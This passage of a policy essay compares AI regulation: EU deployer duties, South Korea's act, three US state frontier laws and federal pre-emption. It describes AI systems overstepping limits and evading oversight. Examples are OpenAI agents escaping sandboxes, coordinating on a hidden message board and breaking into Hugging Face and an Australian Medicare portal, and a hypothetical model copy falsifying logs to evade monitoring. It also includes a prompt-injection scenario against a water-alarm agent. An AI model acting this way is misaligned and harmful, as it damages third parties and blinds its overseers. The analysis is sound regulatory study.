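Suspending the monitor leaves the works less protected against an overdose, and Article 26 doesn't expressly require a deployer to keep a fallback, though Montana's bill originally did.

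Suppose the operator didn't take a sample and one elderly customer died. Under the draft guidance, the company would have to tell the vendor within 24 hours, and then tell the importer or distributor and the authorities. The vendor must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation. If the company or its vendor comes under equivalent reporting rules, the death may have to be reported under those rules instead.

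These duties would be much the same whether the waterworks served 2,000 people or two million. The Act lets a provider scale its quality management to the size of its organisation, but it does not scale a deployer's duties to the number of people the deployer could poison.

### The postponement to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The duties for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The legislators signed the amendment on 8 July 2026. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect on 27 July.

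The legislators postponed the original date mainly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that providers need to show compliance, and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. In the amendment's recitals, the European Parliament and Council say that enforcing the original date would have raised costs by more than they could justify. This is a serious argument for providers, because without a standard a vendor has to guess how much testing is enough and may have to redo it when the standard is published.

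The argument for postponement is weaker for deployers. A water company doesn't need a European standard to put a competent person in charge, keep logs for six months or switch off a system that looks dangerous. Some of its other duties depend on the provider, since it can't follow instructions until the provider has written them. The legislators could have brought the simpler duties into force on time, but they postponed all the deployers' duties.

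In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor raised a broader concern about delaying the core rules for high-risk systems while AI was developing so quickly. A deployer that buys a system in 2026 will run it for well over a year before any Article 26 duty could apply.

For many systems, the duties may never apply. A system that was on the market or in use before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the recitals, the exemption applies by type and model, so it depends on when the provider sold the first unit. If a vendor sells one chlorine monitor in November 2027, a water company that installs an identical one in 2031 could be exempt from the duties in Article 26. This gives vendors a reason to release products just before the deadline and then avoid redesigning them, even where a redesign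 would make them safer.

The rules are stricter for systems intended for public authorities, with a final deadline of 2 August 2030. If a public authority runs the works in one town and a private company runs the works in the next, the two operators could therefore have different duties for the same monitor.

Since February 2025, deployers have had a general duty to address their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The amendment weakened this duty too, so deployers must now take measures to support AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

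### Whether the list follows the risk

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, supports risk-based regulation but argues in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the Act does not keep its promise to match the strictness of the rules to the size of the risk. He thinks risk-based regulation should weigh benefits as well as harms, rest on evidence and a clear method, impose burdens in proportion to the danger, and adapt when an assessment proves wrong. He also thinks it should regulate applications rather than the technology itself.

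Ebers argues that the Act falls short on several of these tests. It has no proper comparison of risks and benefits, the legislators relied on little empirical evidence, and they classified whole categories of use from the top down instead of examining each case. As a result, the Act regulates too much in some areas and too little in others. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association whose members would benefit from a narrower Act, supported the research, though Ebers states that the views are his own.

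The water example supports part of his criticism. A waterworks that serves a village has the same duties as one that supplies a capital city, while a flood-control dam that could drown thousands may have none. A law based on probability and severity would not draw the boundary there. The neglect of benefits also matters, because if the cost of compliance deters a company from buying a monitor that would have prevented overdoses, the Act will have made the water more dangerous.

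Case-by-case classification, though, depends on the judgement of whoever examines each case, and the US federal experience suggests that assessors who also want to use a system may be too willing to decide it isn't high-risk. A fixed list is crude, but it makes it harder for a company to argue that its system should be exempt. Ebers acknowledges that the Act already contains some individual assessment, since a provider can document that its system isn't high-risk.

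Ebers's demand for evidence is hardest to meet where the possible harm is greatest. Too few towns, if any, have been poisoned by AI dosing software for anyone to calculate a rate, and a regulator that waited for one would act only after people had died. Ebers uses Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, and he accepts that risk-based regulation works best on problems that people can measure and usually needs additional rules for the others. A precautionary list of dangerous uses could be one such rule.

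Ebers thinks regulators can fix most of the Act's faults without replacing it, by using guidelines, standards and the Commission's powers to supplement it. The legislators have since accepted the part of his criticism that concerns overregulation. They justified the new definition of a safety component by warning that the old one could classify systems as high-risk when a risk-based approach did not warrant it. They did not, however, add flood-control dams or chemical plants to Annex III.

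### Misuse that the provider did not foresee

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act assumes AI systems have clear boundaries when they enter service, carry fairly stable risks afterwards, and have a provider and a deployer with separate roles. AI agents fit none of these assumptions well, because they can use outside tools, plan over long periods and change their behaviour as they work.

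In one experiment, Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock competently, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Anthropic later improved the system, and results in its own offices got much better. At the *Wall Street Journal*, however, the improved version lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The losses were trivial, but customers had exploited the agent in ways that Anthropic's tests had not prepared it for.

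Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse. Under Article 9, the provider must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable interactions with other AI systems. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and react when it sees danger, but it does not have to think of new ways someone could misuse the system at its own site.

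Suppose the water company uses a general-purpose agent to read maintenance reports and adjust alarm limits. An attacker sends a report containing hidden instructions, and the agent raises the limit so far that the alarm will never sound. The agent's original developer could foresee in general that attackers hide instructions in documents, but it could not know that this customer had connected the agent to a chlorine alarm. The company did know, and was much better placed to ask what a forged report could do.

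There are good replies to this criticism. Requiring a small company to predict every novel attack would be unreasonable, and a specialist vendor usually knows more about attacks than its customers do. The water company in this example might have become the agent's provider under Article 25, which would give it the full Article 9 duty to consider foreseeable misuse. A water company subject to NIS2 must also manage its cybersecurity risks, regardless of gaps in the AI Act. The GPAI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models, includes extensive measures against misuse.

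These replies still leave a gap for a company that buys a finished high-risk agent and uses it as instructed. The duty to suspend helps after the first sign of trouble, which may be too late if an alarm fails, though it is enough if the loss is a games console. A modest addition would require infrastructure operators, before connecting an agent, to list what it can control and test what happens when someone feeds it false information. They would not need to predict every attack, because limiting what the agent can change works even against attacks nobody has thought of.

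### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's duties have been in force since 22 January 2026, when its AI Basic Act took effect. The Act covers "high-impact AI", meaning AI that could significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or basic rights in a listed field. The fields include energy supply, drinking water production, nuclear facilities, transport, health care, hiring and loans, so the same duties cover both physical dangers and decisions about individuals.

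A business that offers a product or service based on AI must first check whether the AI is high-impact, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the answer. If it is, the business must tell users in advance. It must also do the following:

- prepare and operate a risk management plan;
- be able to explain the AI's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used to train it, as far as is technically feasible;
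- adopt measures to protect users;
- have people manage and supervise the AI;
- keep documents that show what it did to make the AI safe and reliable.

The Act's enforcement decree requires the business to keep these documents for five years. It also credits the business with work the developer has already done, unless the business has significantly changed the AI's functions. Businesses need only make an effort to assess the AI's effects on basic rights.

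These duties apply to "AI business operators", which are AI developers and companies that use a developer's AI to provide AI products or services. Someone who only receives such a product is a "user" and does not have to write a plan. A water company that buys dosing software for its own treatment works is probably a user, because it doesn't provide AI products or services. Drinking water is on the list, but the vendor, which doesn't run the works, would then have to write the risk management plan.

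The ministry can investigate suspected breaches and order a business to correct them or stop. A business can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring such an order or for failing to tell users about high-impact AI. A business that fails to prepare a risk management plan can therefore be fined only if it ignores an order to correct the failure. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a large energy or transport company, an order to stop using the AI would cost far more than the fine.

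## California, New York and Illinois: laws that define catastrophe in numbers

South Korea's act applies to AI that could significantly endanger human life, with no minimum number of lives at stake. The laws in California, New York and Illinois cover only disasters that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. They bind only the companies that train the most powerful AI models, so a utility that uses one of those models to run its grid has no duties under these laws.

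Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the other two laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

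### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The three laws define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. In California's version, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a loss above the threshold. The loss must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

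- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislators did not define "foreseeable" or "material", so the laws give a number for the size of the harm but not for its probability. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 5,000 chance each year that its model will help someone release a pathogen that kills 10,000 people, an expected loss of two deaths a year. One company might call that risk material and another remote, and the developer is the first to decide.

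A model can contribute materially without being the main cause. If a terrorist group already has a laboratory and a pathogen, a model that solves the one production problem the group couldn't has probably contributed materially, but a model that only corrects the spelling in the group's emails has not.

The list of conduct leaves out ordinary accidents. Suppose the water company from earlier sections lets a frontier model set its chlorine dose, and the model misreads a sensor and poisons 60 people. A human operator who made the same honest mistake would not have committed murder or assault. The model also has not attacked anything or escaped anyone's control, so the poisoning seems to fall outside the definition even though it exceeds the casualty threshold.

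Some deliberate harm may fall outside it too. If a hacker directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, a human is supervising the model. A court might decide that a criminal's supervision isn't "meaningful", but the more natural reading is that the attack doesn't qualify unless the model also evades control.

There are three exclusions. The first covers information publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks). A model that repeats a textbook's account of a nerve agent therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the law, but one that helps a user fix a failed synthesis probably does. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government. The third covers harm from the model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute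 to the harm.

### Where the numbers came from

California's legislators first tried to define an AI catastrophe in 2024, in SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill used the term "critical harm" and defined its scope differently from the later SB 53. Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He then convened a working group of experts to draft a policy framework, and SB 53 followed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

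| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | The three enacted laws |
|---|---|---|
| People | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Money | At least $500 million in damage, adjusted for inflation | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss, with no adjustment |
| Number of incidents | A "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure could count together | One incident |
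| Cyberattacks | By the model, or by someone following its precise instructions | By the model, without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Those that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |
| Anything else | Other grave harms of comparable severity | Evading the control of the developer or user |

The casualty threshold became more precise and the financial one doubled. The enacted law's list of conduct is also narrower in most respects. Under SB 1047, a poisoning caused by a model's gross negligence might have counted as a critical harm, provided a court could determine what gross negligence means for a model.

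New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in 2025, with a threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. As a compromise, she and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replaced much of the bill with California's wording. This roughly halved New York's casualty threshold, apparently as a side effect.

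The legislative findings of SB 1047 and SB 53 do not explain the figures. They describe threats such as biological attacks and AI-enabled hacking, but these would fit a threshold of 20 or 500 deaths equally well. In Illinois, the sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. This is a reason to act early, but it does not explain why the threshold is 50 deaths.

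Any such number is partly arbitrary, but using the same one in all three states at least saves developers from running three different assessments. The figures may be hard to revise, however. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but does not require it to review the casualty or damage thresholds.

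### Forty-nine deaths, many small thefts and a failed update

The laws add deaths and serious injuries together without weighting them, so 51 serious injuries would meet the threshold but 50 deaths alone would not. If a model helped an attacker release a nerve agent that killed 49 people and seriously injured nobody else, the attack would fall below the threshold. Two serious injuries in addition to those deaths would put it above.

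The exact number matters more after an attack, when the developer has to decide whether to report it, than before one. Before an attack, the developer has to assess what its model could help someone do, and it cannot ensure that a nerve agent attack aided by the model would kill fewer than 50 people.

One kind of reportable "critical safety incident" is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". If an attack killed fewer people than the threshold but could easily have killed thousands, the state could argue that a catastrophic risk had materialised. The developer could reply that no catastrophe on the statute's scale had occurred. The same laws set a much lower threshold for loss of control, which is one death or bodily injury. One death is similarly enough for a "serious incident" in the EU.

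The requirement of a single incident is harder to apply. If an unsupervised AI agent stole $20,000 from each of 60,000 small companies over a year, the total would be $1.2 billion. The developer would argue that there were 60,000 incidents, and the state would argue that one agent ran one campaign. None of the laws defines "incident". California's legislators instructed courts to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which would help the state. But the state would have a much weaker case if 60,000 unrelated criminals had each used the model to steal $20,000, even though the total loss would be the same.

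Financial loss without physical damage is harder still, as an accident that did not involve AI shows. In July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty software update that crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and estimated losses ran into billions of dollars.

Suppose a frontier model had written the update and released it without supervision. Because there was only one update, the outage would easily meet the single-incident test. Whether the loss is large enough depends on what counts as property. According to Counsel Stack, California's code defines it as "tangible or intangible property", which should include lost data. But much of the cost of such an outage comes from cancelled bookings and idle staff, and most of the computers work again once repaired. Courts often treat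 lost income separately from property damage, and the laws do not specify whether income lost during an outage counts. They exclude any fall in the value of equity, so a drop in CrowdStrike's share price would not have counted.

The list of conduct would probably exclude the outage anyway, because releasing a bad update by mistake is not a cyberattack, a theft or an escape from control. Under these laws, a similar accident that cost $50 billion would still not be a catastrophe, but a model's theft of $2 billion from a bank in one night would be.

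### Which developers have duties

A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need more than three years to do that many. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which developers use to adjust a model after its original training.

A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, such a model. Under California's definition, the developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. A hospital that adjusts someone else's frontier model using its own records doesn't become a frontier developer, because its own share of the computing is tiny. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, a customer can take on a provider's duties by substantially modifying a high-risk system.

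All frontier developers have to report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic information when they release a model. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Money from investors doesn't count as revenue, so a well-funded start-up could train a frontier model and avoid the heavier duties until its revenue passed the threshold.

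All three laws reserve civil penalties for large developers. A smaller frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, but faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't. California's legislators wrote in their findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That explains why smaller developers have less paperwork, but it doesn't explain why a company already at the frontier should face no penalty for hiding a death.

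### A developer that uses its own model

These laws use "deploy" more narrowly than usual. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to someone outside the company, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. A company that runs an unreleased model on its own servers for its own work has not deployed it in this sense, but the definition of catastrophic risk covers this case because it lists "use" alongside development, storage and deployment.

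Suppose a large AI laboratory finishes training a model in January and plans to release it in June. In the meantime, several hundred copies of the model, with access to the company's servers, write code for its successor. Before the laboratory uses the model "extensively" in this way, its published safety framework must explain how the laboratory reviews the risks and its safeguards. The framework must also cover the risk that the model will get around the company's oversight.

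The laboratory then sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California, the laboratory can choose that other schedule itself and inform the state, but under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state office must agree to it.

The requirement to provide a summary of "any assessment" is the closest these laws come to a duty on a user of AI, and it applies to systems that outsiders can't see. But the laws don't specify how often the company has to make an assessment, and the summaries are confidential. The public report on a new model is due only on release, so if the laboratory never releases the model, the public may learn nothing about it.

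Suppose one of the copies gives itself extra permissions and falsifies its logs to evade the company's monitoring. Even if nobody is hurt, the developer must report this if it happened outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. This improves on the EU's incident rules, which mostly omit near misses, though the developer initially decides whether the increase was material.

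The rule on stolen models is much weaker. If spies steal a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves), the laboratory has to report this as a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. By then the thieves may have had the model for a year. SB 1047 would have counted the theft as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

### Frameworks, reports and audits

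A large developer's main duty is to publish the framework, follow it and review it every year. In it, the company describes how it decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, how it uses outside experts, how it protects unreleased weights, and who in the company makes sure this happens. When it releases a model, it also publishes summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

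None of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety. Each company chooses its own thresholds, just as NIST's framework lets organisations choose how much risk to tolerate. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own promises, so a company that makes detailed promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. SB 1047 would have gone further. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down completely.

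Having to publish their frameworks puts some pressure on companies to write serious ones, because journalists, customers and rival firms can compare them. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. New York's legislators also tried to discourage vagueness by requiring each framework to describe the company's methods "in detail", a phrase that isn't in California's law.

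The three laws otherwise differ mainly in deadlines and checks. The details for Illinois come from the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, and from law firms' summaries of the enacted law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
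| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

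The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objected that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce its law. New York has the same problem, and it may be worse there because the RAISE Act lacks whistleblower protections. MultiState notes that earlier drafts of the act included both those protections and outside audits.

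Illinois requires developers to be audited, a duty with no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Senate's text, the auditor and the developer can have no financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer substantially complied, where it fell short and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

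The auditor checks compliance with the law, but the law lets the company set its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had fully followed a weak framework. The audit is still useful because outsiders can read the framework and judge whether its promises are weak, but they can't see whether the company keeps them.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, compared with the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover for breaches of deployers' duties. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A company might care more about the publicity than the fine, but the publicity also depends on the attorney general bringing a case. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and contacts. Under the Illinois Senate's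 text, the state's emergency management agency can itself, after a hearing, fine a company $1,000 for each day the statement is missing or remains false.

### Why hospitals and utilities have no duties

These laws place no duties on a hospital that uses a frontier model to manage its drug stocks, or on a utility that lets the same model switch power lines. Placing duties only on developers makes sense for some of the listed harms. A hospital can't tell whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and a thousand hospitals testing for this would learn little that the developer couldn't learn by testing once. The developer can also fix a fault in the model for all its customers, and the state has only a few companies to monitor.

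Supporters can add that users are still bound by other legal duties, which all three laws leave in place. A hospital, for example, can still lose its licence or face negligence claims. Requiring every user to write a framework would also be expensive, and most of the documents would repeat what the developer had already published.

A developer testing a model in its own laboratory doesn't know what its customers will connect the model to. Suppose a developer runs agents in its own data centre, and a utility uses agents built on the same model to control a high-voltage network. The developer must have a plan for its agents evading control, but the utility doesn't need one, even though its agents could cut off power to several cities. The developer should consider such uses when it assesses the model, because releasing the model could contribute materially to the disaster, but it can't check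 whether this particular utility has kept a manual override.

Reporting has the same gap. In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If one of the utility's agents ignores a command to stop and injures a worker, the utility will know first and may have good reason to keep quiet, since it could be sued. The utility can report the incident to the state, as any member of the public can, but it doesn't have to tell the state or the developer. Other utilities might keep using the model without hearing about the problem.

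Legislators could fill most of this gap without requiring a framework from every hospital. They could limit the duty to critical infrastructure where a frontier model acts without approval. Operators would have to report dangerous behaviour to the developer and keep a way to switch the model off. EU deployers will have a similar reporting duty from December 2027. Complying would cost little compared with running a power network, and operators wouldn't have to assess anything they cannot see.

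Even then, the definition of catastrophic risk would have to change to fit operators. The disasters a utility or water company is most likely to cause are accidents, and the three laws exclude most of these.

### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law in early December 2026. At that time, no federal statute had displaced the three states' laws.

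Supporters of pre-emption had been trying to override state AI laws for well over a year. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

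In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's original act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's reply that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws. EPIC's position on the executive order is easy to defend because the order directs officials to bring lawsuits and withhold money but doesn't repeal any state law.

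Political pressure has been more effective than legal argument in at least one state. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill similar to California's. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

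An early House draft would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The main proposal since July has been the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill as introduced would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill would expressly preserve state rules for deployers and users, so a state could still regulate a utility that uses AI but would have much less power over the company that built the model.

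Industry groups want one national rule because they fear that companies will face different definitions and duties in each state. The three frontier laws are weak evidence for this concern, since they share a definition and most of their duties. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

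Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave subjects such as fraud and children's safety to the states. This division is sensible in principle, because a pathogen released in Illinois would spread to other states. But when Pritzker signed SB 315, he complained that Congress had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. A state that gave up its law now would have no federal law to replace it.

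Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November 2026 elections, and Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Under such a "floor", someone would have to decide which law is stricter. If Congress required yearly audits and incident reports within 15 days, Illinois's 72-hour deadline would presumably survive. California's law would be harder to judge, because it has the same 15-day deadline but does not require audits.

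## The duties compared and tested on the AI agent incidents of 2026

California's frontier law was the only one of the three in force in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into the systems of two other organisations. Both break-ins fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe, and the state's emergency office concluded that OpenAI did not have to report even the larger one. The other two regimes did not cover the agents either, partly because of when and where they applied and partly because of how legislators had written the duties.

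### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Whom it binds | Trigger | Harms that count | Main demands | Who checks | After a breach | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 act | Deployers and developers | AI is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Unlawful discrimination | Risk management policy, impact assessments, notices | Deployer; attorney general on request | Action by the attorney general | Never enforced; repeal takes effect 1 January 2027 |
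| Colorado, 2026 act | Deployers and developers | AI materially influences a consequential decision | Decisions that go against a person | Notices, explanations, human review | Attorney general | Fines, often after a chance to cure | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Montana | Deployers whose AI controls critical infrastructure | A "critical" AI system | Not specified | Write a policy after deployment | Nobody | No penalty | In force |
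| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | AI output is a principal basis for a significant decision or action | Harm to rights, services, safety, infrastructure or strategic assets | Testing, assessment, oversight, fail-safe where practicable | Mostly the agency itself | Stop using the AI | In force |
| EU AI Act, deployers' duties | Public and private deployers | A listed use or regulated product | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Follow instructions, oversee, suspend, report | National authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Start in December 2027 for listed uses |
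| South Korea | Businesses offering AI products or services | High-impact AI in a listed field | Danger to life, safety or basic rights | Operate a risk management plan, supervise the AI | Science ministry | Correction order, then a small fine | In force, with no fines in the first year |
| California, New York and Illinois | Frontier developers | Training above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, from listed conduct | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | State offices; auditors in Illinois from 2028 | $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for repeats outside California | California in force; the others start 1 January 2027 |

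Colorado's acts deal with harm to individuals, while the frontier laws are mainly about disasters. The federal, European and South Korean rules cover both unfair decisions and physical danger, but they impose much the same duties for a system that could wrongly refuse a loan as for one that could poison a town.

Montana, South Korea and the frontier states mainly require a document. Developers covered by the frontier states' laws have to follow theirs and South Korean businesses have to operate theirs, but a Montana deployer only has to write one. Federal agencies and EU deployers have to take more practical steps, such as testing a system or switching it off. An AI agent can escape its limits within hours, so a policy helps only if someone has already turned it into a blocked connection or an alarm that staff act on.

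In every regime now in force, the organisation itself is the first to judge whether a system or event is serious enough to trigger the duty. Illinois will be the first regime to routinely send in an outsider.

The penalties don't match the size of the harm either. The National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) puts the maximum fine under Colorado's new act at $20,000 per violation. If each missing explanation counts separately, a furniture maker that rejects 760 applicants without giving reasons could owe $15.2 million, though the attorney general may let it correct the fault first. A frontier developer that conceals a fatal loss of control in California faces at most $1 million for that violation.

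### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack: the already released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model it did not intend to release. It switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers so that it could measure the models' full ability. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to have no open route to the internet.

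According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents got onto the internet from 8 July and into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They were looking for answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to break into another company.

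OpenAI gave limited access to three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Greenblatt writes in his summary that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Mission Local reports that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face recorded 17,600 hacking actions, according to *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for state legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

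The agents downloaded four private code repositories, obtained credentials and some internal data, and gained administrator-level control of one group of servers. They also exploited one other outside service. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data, and no injuries are known.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, eleven days after the agents first got out. It linked this to the intrusion and told Hugging Face on 20 July, then announced it publicly the next day.

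OpenAI had missed earlier chances to respond. Agents had begun leaving each other notes in May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team saw part of this around that time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board and to the test behind it, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service and took it offline. It resumed the cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents got out again a day later. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

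Outsiders can't say much more about why they didn't. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well the company had responded. The account of May and June therefore comes largely from OpenAI, whose own conduct is in question.

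### The Medicare statistics portal

The Hugging Face intrusion led OpenAI to review billions of past test and training runs. It found that on 18 June (early on 19 June local time) one of its internal agents had broken into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released to parliament.

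OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then broke into a portal where researchers look up Medicare statistics. It retrieved public and non-public files, which contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

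OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office was told on 19 September and the public on 24 September, fourteen weeks after the breach.

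Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had taken actions nobody intended.

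### Dates and borders

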